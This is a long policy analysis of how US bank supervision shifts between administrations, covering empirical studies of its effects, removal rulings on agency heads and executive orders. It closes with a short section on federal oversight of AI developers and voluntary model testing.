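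The pattern appears under very different political systems, so it does not depend on America's two parties. But Dagher chose only booms that ended in crisis. To learn how dangerous loosening usually is, researchers would also need to study booms in which governments loosened regulation and no crisis followed.

Elections may still be part of the cause. In a mathematical model by Almasi, Dagher and Prato (*Regulatory Cycles*, 2022), politicians who want to win votes make regulation follow the financial cycle more than is good for the economy. If the model is right, a politician of either party would be tempted to loosen regulation in a boom.

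### Eccles against Crowley

In the 1930s, two officials serving the same Democratic president disagreed about whether the strictness of bank supervision should change with the economy. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, an American Affairs review of a history by Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, describes the dispute.

Fed chair Marriner Eccles wanted supervisors to help manage the economy. Fixed rules could restrain banks, but could not adapt to conditions or encourage banks to lend more in a slump. He wanted the Fed to become the only federal bank supervisor. President Franklin Roosevelt resisted at first, but became more sympathetic when he heard that examiners were "harassing" small banks for making the business loans his administration wanted.

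Leo Crowley, who chaired the new FDIC, thought supervisors should discourage risk whatever the Fed believed about the economy. His job was to protect the deposit insurance fund, which pays when banks fail but gains little when they lend successfully. Eccles wanted Roosevelt to combine the three agencies into one, but Roosevelt never did.

Their disagreement came partly from their jobs. An official responsible for the whole economy has a reason to ease supervision when credit is scarce, while an insurer has a reason to keep it steady. The agencies' 1993 programme followed Eccles's thinking by easing supervision to revive lending after a credit crunch. But examiners stayed lenient until at least 1998, through several years of fast growth. Supervisors who vary strictness with the economy need to tighten again in good times, when Coffee and Dagher would expect political pressure against tightening.

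### Which parts move with elections

The table compares the two explanations across the main changes since 1989.

| Period | President's party | Condition of banking | Change in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1992 | Republican | Credit crunch | Slightly stricter |
| 1993–1998 | Democratic | Boom | Slightly more lenient |
| 2008 | Republican | Crisis | Somewhat stricter |
| 2009–2014 | Democratic | After the crisis | Stricter |
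| 2018–2020 | Republican | Growth, then the pandemic | More lenient |
| 2021–2022 | Democratic | Fast growth, then rising interest rates | No clear change |
| 2023–2024 | Democratic | Three large bank failures | Calls for stricter supervision, with mixed evidence of change |
| 2025–2026 | Republican | No new crisis | More lenient |

In the first three periods, strictness followed crises and booms more closely than it followed the party in power. From 2009 to 2020 both explanations fit, because Democrats took over during a crisis and Republicans during a long expansion.

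The next two changes of president help to show whether strictness follows the party in power or follows crises. When Biden took office in 2021 there was no banking crisis, and supervision did not clearly tighten. Officials called for more forceful supervision only after the bank failures of 2023. This favours the crisis explanation, although Biden's Vice Chair for Supervision did not start until July 2022 and had little time to change anything before the banks failed.

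The 2024 election explains the loosening of supervision in 2025 much better than the financial cycle does. Trump returned to office in January 2025, less than two years after the 2023 bank failures. Within months, new agency leaders stopped examining banks for reputation risk, and by the end of October they had raised the standard for issuing a matter requiring attention (MRA). If strictness depended only on crises, it should have lasted longer after the failures.

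Elections therefore most clearly affect what leaders can write down, such as the grounds for an MRA, the definition of a good rating and the list of risks that examiners may consider. They also affect what supervision is used for. American Affairs argues that supervision is too useful for any administration to give up, and that the debate over weakening it may distract from how each side wants to use it. The OCC's recent record supports this. The agency has narrowed the grounds for criticising banks' finances and controls, but it has also examined the largest national banks' reasons for refusing customers.

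Examiners' everyday judgements seem to depend less on elections. Rating standards for all but the largest banks barely changed between 1991 and 2011, and the number of public enforcement actions did not rebound under Biden's appointees. MRAs and spoken warnings probably change faster under new leaders, because examiners can adjust them without a formal legal process. Outsiders cannot check this without yearly counts of new MRAs across several administrations.

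Public enforcement may follow elections more closely in the future. The OCC expects to take fewer actions under its 2026 rule, which puts its new leaders' priorities into a binding standard. If enforcement falls sharply from 2027, the change will be easier to trace to an election than any change in the years Klein and Connell studied.

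## Does stricter supervision make banks safer, and at what cost?

Most studies that can isolate the effect of supervision find that more of it generally makes banks safer. The sizes of the benefit and the drawbacks are less certain. Stricter examiners can reduce lending by banks that are short of capital, but in one large US case stronger banks lent more.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Examiners spend extra time on banks that are already in trouble. Suppose close supervision cuts a weak bank's chance of failing from 30% to 20%, while a healthy bank that examiners rarely visit has a 5% chance. The weak bank is still four times as likely to fail, so comparing the two banks makes supervision look harmful even though it cut the weak bank's risk by a third.

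*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) found that Fed examiners spent two to three times as many hours on poorly rated holding companies as on highly rated ones. Before any correction for this, more hours were associated with more bad loans and more volatile earnings. Researchers therefore look for banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

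Some papers study the amount of supervision, such as examiner hours, and others study its strictness. The difference matters because an agency could keep all its examiners but tell them to criticise banks less.

### When the supervisors left Little Rock

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and traditionally make home mortgage loans. In the early 1980s, 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach.

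The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them. A separate staff of examiners checked the thrifts' books, but the number of examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many lasted less than a day. The FDIC's later history of the 1980s also records that examinations fell and stayed low in 1984 and 1985.

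Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used this accident to measure the effect of supervision. They compared changes after the move at federally chartered thrifts in the district with changes at those elsewhere, which followed the same rules. For example, if risky investments grew by six percentage points of assets in the district and by one point elsewhere, they would attribute the five-point difference to the loss of supervision.

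They found that thrifts in the district:

- put about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more of their assets into risky property investments, on average, with the gap passing 7 points by the end of 1985;
- grew 15–21% more than thrifts elsewhere;
- reported slightly higher capital ratios, but only by using accounting devices, without which their ratios fell by about one point.

By the mid-1980s, thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could make many of them insolvent. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures and cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because they based it on how often thrifts with similar risks failed in other districts.

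Supervisors also took longer to close insolvent thrifts. Failures in the district cost the fund about 30 percentage points more, as a share of the thrift's assets, than comparable failures elsewhere.

The local economy, including the boom and bust in Texas oil and property, is unlikely to explain these results. They hardly change without the Texas thrifts, and thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Similar commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase.

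In early 1986 the other 11 districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners to the Dallas district for six weeks. Enforcement actions jumped, and the additional risk-taking stopped.

### What extra attention achieves

The Dallas case is extreme because supervision almost disappeared. Hirtle and colleagues studied smaller differences in supervision, using the Fed's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion in assets could therefore be one of the most important in St Louis but attract little notice in New York.

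The companies at the top of each district received more than twice as many examiner hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each with two similar companies that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. In the simplest comparison, the top companies' share of bad loans was 25% lower and their earnings were 40% less volatile. The difference in bad loans was greatest when the industry was doing badly. Profits and growth did not differ significantly.

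The researchers estimate that 20% more examiner hours reduces the risk of default as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. That is a large benefit for a modest increase in hours, so the estimate deserves some caution. The biggest bank in a region may also be safer because it has more loyal customers or better managers. The results held when the researchers also matched companies on recent profits and stock market value, but this matching could not rule out every such difference.

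The top companies did not have significantly more MRAs than their matches between 2009 and 2014. This fits Michelle Bowman's view that more findings do not mean better supervision. But it suggests that examiners reduce risk partly through ordinary meetings and questions, so an agency that cuts examiner hours along with findings could lose some of that reduction in risk.

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) combined the district rankings with two other causes of uneven attention. When some banks in a district need more examiners, fewer are available for the rest. Small, sound banks can go two years between some examinations, which makes examiner hours rise and fall on a fixed schedule.

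By one estimate, doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means the bank fails or receives one of the two worst ratings. For banks already in poor condition, the reduction is about 8 points.

Their estimate for failure alone is harder to take literally. They calculate that doubling the hours cuts the chance of failure by about one percentage point, but the average chance was only 0.5%, so the average bank's chance would fall below zero. The calculation extrapolates a small effect to a much larger change in hours than the estimate can support.

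The Fed's supervision staff grew by about half after the 2008 crisis, but slowly. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Fed had started 2007 with its 2014 staff. The Fed also moved supervisors' hours from small banks to large ones. This reduced risk at the large banks but increased it by more at the small ones. The shift may still have been worthwhile, because the failure of a large bank does much more damage.

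### What stricter examiners do

Federal examiners are tougher than the state examiners who alternate with them at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found the widest gap in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. It also found that banks report more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal examiners. The examiners are probably making banks admit to losses, since the loans themselves are unlikely to have become worse in so short a time.

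State examiners then reverse some of the downgrades. They are more lenient when local unemployment is high and when their agencies have fewer staff and less money. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This is weaker evidence that leniency is dangerous, because high unemployment could cause both.

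#### The end of a lenient agency

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac, which both failed in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS, and in July 2011 its 708 remaining thrifts moved to the OCC and FDIC. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2022) found that the new supervisors were stricter. The thrifts' reported bad loans, write-offs and provisions for future losses rose by 20–30% relative to their usual levels.

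The thrifts increased their small business lending by about 9–10% on average relative to commercial banks in the same counties, even though banks that have to recognise losses have less capital to support new loans. The increase came from thrifts with plenty of capital. Those with below-median capital ratios lent less, and the biggest cuts were at thrifts whose Tier 1 capital was under 10% of their risk-weighted assets.

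The increase in lending seems to have come partly from better management. In formal agreements with thrifts, the new supervisors were more likely to demand changes to risk ratings, stress tests and collateral monitoring. Lending grew most at thrifts that replaced directors or executives, or that adopted formal risk models. Granja and Leuz found no sign that the new loans were riskier.

Many of these demands concerned procedures and management, so this evidence bears on the dispute over the 2025 and 2026 standards. It supports the critics who say weak controls can do financial harm even before they cause a loss. The evidence is not decisive, because thrifts that changed their managers may already have been planning to expand. Thrifts were also moving away from mortgages after the crisis, although Granja and Leuz found that this did not explain the increase.

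#### Strictness during a crisis

The most recent of these studies, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), examined differences in supervisors' strictness during the 2008 crisis. Stricter supervision led banks to recognise more losses, which reduced their equity and made supervisors more likely to close them, and to close them sooner. Failures then cost the FDIC less, but lending could shrink.

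Strict supervision can therefore increase bank failures in the short run, although the Dallas case shows that a lack of supervision also leads to more failures. Before a crisis, supervisors can prevent failures by stopping banks from taking dangerous risks. Once banks are insolvent, a strict supervisor closes them, while a lenient one lets them keep operating, often at greater cost. Counting failures is a poor way to judge supervisors unless the count covers many years.

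### What supervision costs

Economists have studied reduced lending more than any other drawback of stricter supervision. Hirtle and colleagues note that most earlier research linked tougher supervisory standards to slower loan growth or more cautious lending. Granja and Leuz's results suggest that the effect depends heavily on how much capital banks have when supervisors become stricter.

Banks also have to pay for staff, systems and consultants to satisfy examiners. Eisenbach and colleagues found that extra examiner hours made a bank more likely to have unusually high running costs. But the top companies in Hirtle's study were no less profitable than the companies they were matched with, so any added expense was either small or offset by benefits such as fewer bad loans.

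Looser rules do seem to save banks money. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) covers 91 holding companies from 2015 to early 2020. After the 2018 relief law, the large companies it benefited had lower compliance costs and higher profits, but took more risk. The data end as the pandemic began, too early to show whether the extra risk led to losses. The study is also more about the rules than about how examiners applied them.

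No one appears to have published an estimate of what a typical MRA costs a bank. This is a serious gap because much of the case for the new standards is that banks waste money on minor findings. The OCC's estimate of savings covers its rule as a whole. The agencies could ask a sample of banks what they spent on each finding, then compare spending on findings about paperwork with spending on those about financial risk.

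Supervision can also affect banks it doesn't target. Manser (2015), in *Essays on Banking*, found that when an agency took enforcement action against one bank, its local rivals competed less aggressively. The rivals became more stable, which is good for depositors, but weaker competition can mean worse prices for customers.

Eisenbach and colleagues roughly calculated the cost of hiring more supervisors against the benefit of less bank distress, and concluded that hiring more would be worthwhile. A full calculation would also include what banks spend on compliance and any loans they do not make because of stricter supervision.

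### Do these results apply to the largest banks?

The evidence is weakest for the biggest banks. Hirtle and colleagues had to leave out companies with more than about $100 billion in assets, because no similar companies received less attention from supervisors. Granja and Leuz studied thrifts after the largest had failed.

The Dallas results are especially hard to apply to a large bank today. The thrifts had very little capital, and laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just given them wider powers to invest in commercial property and construction, which few of their managers understood. Today's largest banks hold much more capital, face annual stress tests and answer to several agencies. The thrifts were left almost unsupervised, which would not happen to one of these banks if it lost a third of its examiners.

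Supervision could still matter more at a large bank for other reasons. Anyone reading a thrift's accounts could see that it was moving into construction loans, but a large bank can take risks that are much harder to see from outside. Its failure would also harm more people.

The Dallas case is a closer match for a fast-growing regional bank. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiner hours also fell sharply just before very rapid growth. The case of one bank is not enough to establish that the cut in hours caused the growth or the failure, but the thrift evidence makes it more plausible that reduced supervision mattered.

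### Are swings worse than a steady level?

These studies compare more supervision with less, or strict supervisors with lenient ones, but not steady supervision with supervision that is strict for several years and then lenient for several more. They still give some reasons to expect that the swings themselves do harm.

Weak supervision can do damage faster than strict supervision brings benefits. Thrifts in the Dallas district moved into risky loans soon after the supervisors left, while the lending gains that Granja and Leuz found grew over several years and levelled off only after 2015. If strict supervision lasts just two or three years, banks may pay for new systems and recognise losses without getting most of the benefit. A strict period also cannot fully make up for a lax one. The supervisors who arrived in 1986 stopped thrifts from adding more risk, but the thrifts still held the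 bad loans they had already made.

Examiner hours also have diminishing returns. In the formula that Eisenbach and colleagues use, going from 50 hours to 100 reduces a bank's underlying risk by as much as going from 100 to 200. Suppose an agency spends 50 hours on a bank one year and 150 the next, an average of 100. By this formula, the bank is at best as safe as it would be with a steady 87 hours a year (the square root of 50 × 150), so the swing wastes at least 13% of the examiners' time. Eisenbach and colleagues did not use the formula to study swings, so this is only an inference from it, and strictness may not work the same way as hours.

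Examiners do the most good at weak banks, so an agency should move them as banks' conditions change. The argument is only that it should treat banks in the same condition the same way from year to year.

Switching between strict and lenient supervision may also be costly. In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that inconsistent oversight delays repairs and causes "costly variability" in how banks operate. Banks begin to adjust their accounts as a federal examination approaches, partly for show. A bank that expects a more lenient examiner next year also has a reason to put off an expensive repair. The researchers did not estimate this cost in dollars. Political swings also last longer than the gap between two examinations, so banks may respond to them differently.

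Agencies also lose experienced people and have to train new ones. In 1984 the share of trainees among examiners in the Dallas district was about twice the average across all districts. The district recovered quickly in 1986 only because other districts could lend it experienced staff. A national agency that cuts examiners everywhere has no spare experienced staff to send where they are needed.

Supervisors have usually become stricter during or after a crisis, when many banks are short of capital and most likely to respond by cutting loans. They could tighten with less harm to lending in a boom, when banks can absorb the losses.

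## What lets a new administration change supervision quickly?

Supervision can change soon after an election because the fastest ways to change it need neither a vote in Congress nor public notice. A president can replace some agency heads within days. The new heads can give examiners different instructions within months, but writing a binding rule takes them a year or more, and only Congress can change the statutes.

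### Replacing the leaders

The president appoints all the officials in this table, with the Senate's approval.

| Official | Term | Can the president remove them early? |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller of the Currency | 5 years | Yes, but the president must give the Senate reasons |
| The FDIC's three appointed directors | 6 years | Almost certainly |
| Fed governors | 14 years | Only for cause |
| Vice Chair for Supervision | 4 years | Unclear for the post itself, and only for cause as a governor |

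The OCC is the easiest agency for a new administration to take control of, because it has a single head and the administration can install an acting one without waiting for the Senate. Rodney Hood became Acting Comptroller in February 2025 and ended examinations for reputation risk the next month, well before the Senate confirmed Jonathan Gould as Comptroller.

The Comptroller and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau hold two of the five seats on the FDIC's board, so a president who replaces them needs only one more vote for a majority. In December 2021, Democrats on the board began a review of bank mergers over the objections of its chair, Jelena McWilliams, a Trump appointee. She announced her resignation that month, although her term ran until 2023. The FDIC can also make big changes under a temporary leader. It had already proposed its new standards for criticising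 banks when Meade, a lawyer at Cadwalader, listed Travis Hill as still the acting chairman in December 2025.

The Fed usually changes more slowly. It has seven governors, and one governor's term ends every two years, so a president can count on filling only two seats in four years. But the Vice Chair for Supervision has the most influence over examiners and serves only four years in the post. Michael Barr's term as Vice Chair was due to run until July 2026, but he gave up the post in February 2025, saying that a dispute over it could distract the Fed. He stayed on as a governor. As a result, no court has decided whether a president can take the post away from a governor.

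Barr stayed on the Board as a governor, so Trump had no vacancy to fill and promoted a sitting governor, Michelle Bowman, to vice chair for supervision. Two weeks after she took up the post, the Fed announced that its bank examiners would no longer consider reputation risk.

### What the Supreme Court decided about removal

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC's statute allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused her of none of these and said keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

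On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the president's firing of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove officials who use it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause.

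The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court counted issuing binding regulations, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers. The FDIC writes binding rules and takes enforcement action against banks, so its directors have little protection left against removal. The ruling changes less at the OCC, where presidents could already remove the Comptroller.

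The Fed is the exception. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook, alleging that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while she challenges her removal. It held, five to four, that the president needs cause to remove a governor, and must first explain the evidence and let the governor respond.

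The majority did not fully define "cause", but it set a "substantial threshold" and distinguished real unfitness from the wish for a more agreeable replacement. So a president could not fire a governor merely for being too strict or too lenient with banks.

The majority justified this exception by the long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics, which has little to do with examining banks. But in a footnote it upheld the Fed "with its existing enforcement authorities", so governors seem to keep their protection when they supervise banks. The majority added that Congress might not be able to give the Fed new powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) called it uncertain whether the exception extends beyond monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) said it was also unclear how much executive power the Fed may use while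 its governors have this protection.

These rulings let a new president change the leadership of the OCC and FDIC much sooner than the Fed's. A Democrat who became president in January 2029 could replace the Comptroller and the FDIC's directors immediately. But she would inherit Bowman, whose term as Vice Chair for Supervision runs until later that year, and Fed chair Kevin Warsh, whose term runs until 2030, according to *国会山“翻蓝”冲击美股银行股，关键变量还有这些* (后, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

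### Executive Order 14215

Trump claimed more control over supervision well before these rulings. On 18 February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025) reproduces. It exempts the Fed's monetary policy but not its "supervision and regulation of financial institutions". The order also covers the OCC and FDIC, as RegReport's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025) explains. It tells the agencies to:

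- send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them;
- consult White House officials regularly on policies and priorities;
- follow the president's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law.

The last of these could affect examiners most directly. For example, an Attorney General could issue an opinion on what an "unsafe or unsound practice" means, without first seeking public comment, and expect every examiner to follow it. No Attorney General appears to have done this.

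The order has less effect on everyday supervision. White House review applies to regulations, so it would not normally cover staff memos, matters requiring attention (MRAs) or spoken warnings. The order also lets the White House budget office adjust how agencies spend money from Congress, but the banking agencies mostly fund themselves.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called the order's reach over the Fed a significant but not revolutionary change. It cited a 1981 memorandum that said a president may threaten to fire appointees who don't follow his policies. After *Cook*, that threat is much weaker against a Fed governor, and it is unclear whether defying the order would count as cause for removal. The next president can also revoke the order on the first day.

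### Memos, guidance, rules and statutes

New leaders have to choose how to put their priorities into writing. The quicker methods are also easier for their successors to undo.

| Instrument | How it is made | How successors undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff memo | Senior staff sign it, with no public comment | They issue another memo | The Fed's memo of October 2025, which staff replaced in April 2026 |
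| Guidance | Agencies publish it, sometimes after public comment | They announce its withdrawal | The 2013 leveraged lending guidance, which the OCC and FDIC withdrew in December 2025 |
| Rule | Agencies propose it, take comments and publish their reasons | They repeat the process | The OCC and FDIC's rule on MRAs and unsafe practices |
| Statute | Both chambers pass it and the president signs it | Congress passes another statute | The 2018 law that raised the thresholds for large banks |

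The Fed replaced its memo in less than six months. The OCC and FDIC's joint rule took effect nearly 13 months after the agencies announced it in early October 2025.

A weak instrument can last a long time if nobody in charge wants to remove it. The agencies could have withdrawn the leveraged lending guidance at any time, but it stayed in place for more than 12 years, including all of Trump's first term.

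Presidents of both parties have used the quicker methods. *Presidential Pendulums in Finance*, by the law professor Christina Parajon Skinner on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the leveraged lending guidance as an example from the Obama administration. Her examples from Trump's first term include choosing agency heads who would be lenient in enforcement and pressing agencies to delay rules. Skinner warns that a later administration can undo such changes just as easily.

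The Fed set out its new material-risk tests in a memo, which a new Vice Chair for Supervision could have replaced in weeks, but the president can't easily remove the Fed's leaders. The president can replace the leaders of the OCC and FDIC immediately, but those agencies' standards are in a rule that also binds new leaders.

### How a successor could repeal the joint rule

To repeal the rule, new leaders at the OCC and FDIC would have to publish a proposal, take comments, answer the important ones and explain their decision. If only one agency acted, banks supervised by the other would stay under the current standard. Trump's appointees took more than 21 months from his inauguration to bring the rule into force. At the same pace, a president who took office in January 2029 would have a replacement in force around the November 2030 midterm elections.

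Banks would probably challenge a stricter rule in court, where a judge would ask whether the agencies had considered the evidence and given good reasons. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency that changes a policy must acknowledge the change and justify it, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

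The ban on reputation risk might therefore be harder to repeal than the standards for MRAs. New agency leaders would have to explain why they disagreed with the OCC's statistical test of reputation risk ratings. The agencies published no comparable evidence about weak procedures, so new leaders would have less to rebut if they changed the MRA standards.

A court would also have to decide for itself what the statute means, because since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If a court ruled that "unsafe or unsound practice" requires likely harm, no later Comptroller could return to the broader Horne standard. But a later Comptroller would have a reasonable argument for returning to it, because Congress knew of that standard when it wrote the law.

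New leaders could also make supervision stricter without repealing anything. For example, a new Comptroller could tell examiners that a 30% chance of harm counts as "likely". A bank could object that this stretches the rule, but it would have to appeal or sue, and banks seldom want a public fight with their supervisor over a confidential finding.

### What slows change

Boards slow a new administration when members appointed under the previous one can outvote the new appointees. Fed governors can still do this, but FDIC directors probably can't because the president can now remove them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could slow such boards in other ways, such as requiring a supermajority to approve decisions. That would also slow them in an emergency.

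Career staff have to carry out new instructions, and they may do so slowly or unevenly. The *Slaughter* ruling may weaken this restraint. Congressional Research Service lawyers note that it raises questions, which the justices left open, about job protections for lower-ranking officials and civil servants. Most Fed examiners are harder for a president to influence because they work for regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own.

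State supervisors decide for themselves how strict to be, but only with state-chartered banks. They have usually been more lenient than federal examiners, so they are more likely to soften the effect when federal supervision tightens than to make up for it when federal supervision loosens.

A lawsuit can delay a rule if a judge suspends the rule during the case. Lawsuits are much less likely to stop a memo or a spoken instruction, because outsiders often don't know about it and may struggle to show that it harmed them.

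International standards are probably the weakest restraint. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from major economies, publishes principles for good supervision, and the International Monetary Fund assesses countries against them. Neither can force a US agency to comply.

#### Are staff cuts harder to reverse than rules?

Staff cuts are probably easier to make than to reverse. The Fed would have to hire about 150 people, increasing the reduced staff by 43%, to undo the 30% cut it planned for its supervision division in Washington.

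The Fed could start hiring immediately because it does not need money from Congress. But examiners usually need several years of training and practice before they can lead a difficult examination, and the Fed expanded its supervision staff only slowly after the 2008 crisis. Repealing a rule can restore the old standard word for word, but new staff won't know individual banks as well as the people who left did.

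The difference is smaller if the cuts are small or recent, because an agency can rehire some of its former staff. Nobody appears to have estimated how long the agencies would need to recover from the current cuts.

### Gould's requests to Congress

Gould wants Congress to make part of the new approach permanent. On 1 December 2026 he made three requests to the House Financial Services Committee, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital* (2026). He asked Congress to:

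- clarify that the OCC can bring enforcement cases, including those seeking fines, in federal district court;
- affirm that the banking agencies can supervise companies that provide services to banks, such as those that run their core processing systems, and take action against them;
- pass the FIRM Act, which would permanently bar regulators and supervisors from using reputation risk.

The first request may be a response to *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that people facing fines for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial. Banks could make the same argument against fines that the OCC imposes through its own process.

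The FIRM Act would be much harder to reverse than the OCC and FDIC's rule, and it would bind the Fed, which has not finished its own rule. But the act covers only reputation risk. Gould's three priorities did not include putting the material-harm standard for MRAs into law, so future agency leaders could still change that standard themselves.

### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 54 of the 100 seats in the Senate and about 255 of the 435 in the House (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Republicans keep control until early January, so they have only a few weeks to pass the FIRM Act. The bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

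The new majority can't easily undo the 2026 standards. The Congressional Review Act lets simple majorities in both chambers of a new Congress overturn some rules that agencies completed late in the previous Congress. The joint rule of August 2026 probably qualifies. But Trump could veto the resolution, and Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. On these figures they would be about 35 votes short in the House and up to 13 short in the Senate.

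Democrats can also block Trump's nominees in the Senate (Elliott 2026, *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump*), which gives them some influence over any vacancy at the banking agencies. But this does not remove the current leaders, and acting officials can do a lot. Acting heads began the recent changes at the OCC and the FDIC, and Michael Hsu ran the OCC as Acting Comptroller for most of Joe Biden's presidency.

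Democrats can use their power to investigate more freely than any other. Before the election, *What banks can expect if Democrats sweep Congress* (Williams, 2026) predicted that they would concentrate on oversight of bank regulation, crypto and administration officials. After the election, a banking source told Reuters that Democrats might investigate the pullback in regulation (Anand, Bautzer and Price, 2026, *Banks brace for tighter oversight from US Congress after Democrats sweep*). A Citi analyst quoted in *Wall Street banks brace for ‘political theater’ as Democrats return to power* (Chittum, 2026) thought Democrats could "make life difficult" for banks but not necessarily change their overall direction.

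Hearings could still be useful if they produce better information. For example, committees could ask the Fed how many matters requiring attention (MRAs) it closed or reduced in its 2026 review, and how many of those concerned paperwork. The Fed could answer without naming any bank.

### Should presidents control bank supervisors?

Supporters of presidential control argue that voters need someone to hold responsible, and that voters can remove a president but not an examiner or a Fed governor. The majority in *Slaughter* added that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress, so independence from him doesn't remove politics. Gould made a similar complaint in testimony in February 2026, blaming "unelected bureaucrats" for discouraging prudent risk-taking after the 2008 crisis (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Priorities*, 2026).

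Protection from politicians has not always produced good supervision either, and it does not stop supervisors from growing too close to the banks they oversee. The Fed's governors had strong protection when its examiners deferred to banks before 2008, and when they were slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank.

The case for insulating bank supervisors from politics is that politicians have a reason to put off bad news. A president may prefer easy lending before an election, even if the losses arrive after it. In the early twentieth century, state officials seem to have delayed closing weak banks until after elections for governor. The majority in *Cook* similarly feared that if a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext to fire a Fed governor, the threat would affect what she said and how she voted.

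Skinner accepts that presidents should have some control over financial regulators, but thinks frequent changes are costly. Banks have to keep adjusting to standards they can't predict, and they pass some of the cost on to borrowers. She also worries that faster swings in regulation could make credit booms and busts more frequent. This is plausible, but she does not estimate how large the effect would be.

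Current officials are open about their connection to the president. In June 2026, Gould told the House Financial Services Committee that the OCC was "implementing the President's economic agenda" by keeping the banking system safe and sound (*Statement of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2026), though the statement's cover carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the president's. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in December that regulators had "abandoned any semblance of independence from the White House", in remarks published by the committee's Democrats.

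The accountability argument is strongest for published standards, which voters and banks can read and criticise. It is weak for confidential decisions about individual banks, because voters can't punish a president for leniency they never hear about. A sensible division would let elected leaders shape the published standards but keep them out of individual ratings, findings and closures. Executive Order 14215 directs agency heads to coordinate their "policies and priorities" with the White House, and it doesn't exclude discussion of particular banks.

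## How has US oversight of AI developers changed between administrations?

No US agency supervises AI developers the way examiners supervise banks, with standing access, confidential findings and the power to require corrections. The federal centre that tests AI models has access only because the companies agree, and it can't order them to change anything. Other federal bodies can demand documents or act against a developer that breaks the law, but they don't routinely examine developers. Since 2023, presidents have relied mostly on executive orders and voluntary agreements, which a successor can drop without asking Congress.

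### Biden's reporting duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Most of the order instructed government agencies, but it also required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

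This duty was more like filing quarterly financial reports, as banks do, than undergoing an examination. Officials might learn that a model had done badly in a test, but the order gave them no power to make the developer fix it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required these reports every quarter. It had not finished the regulation when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A completed regulation would have taken longer to undo than an executive order.

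### The testing centre

Biden's Commerce Department also created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the safety institute test their major new models before and after release.

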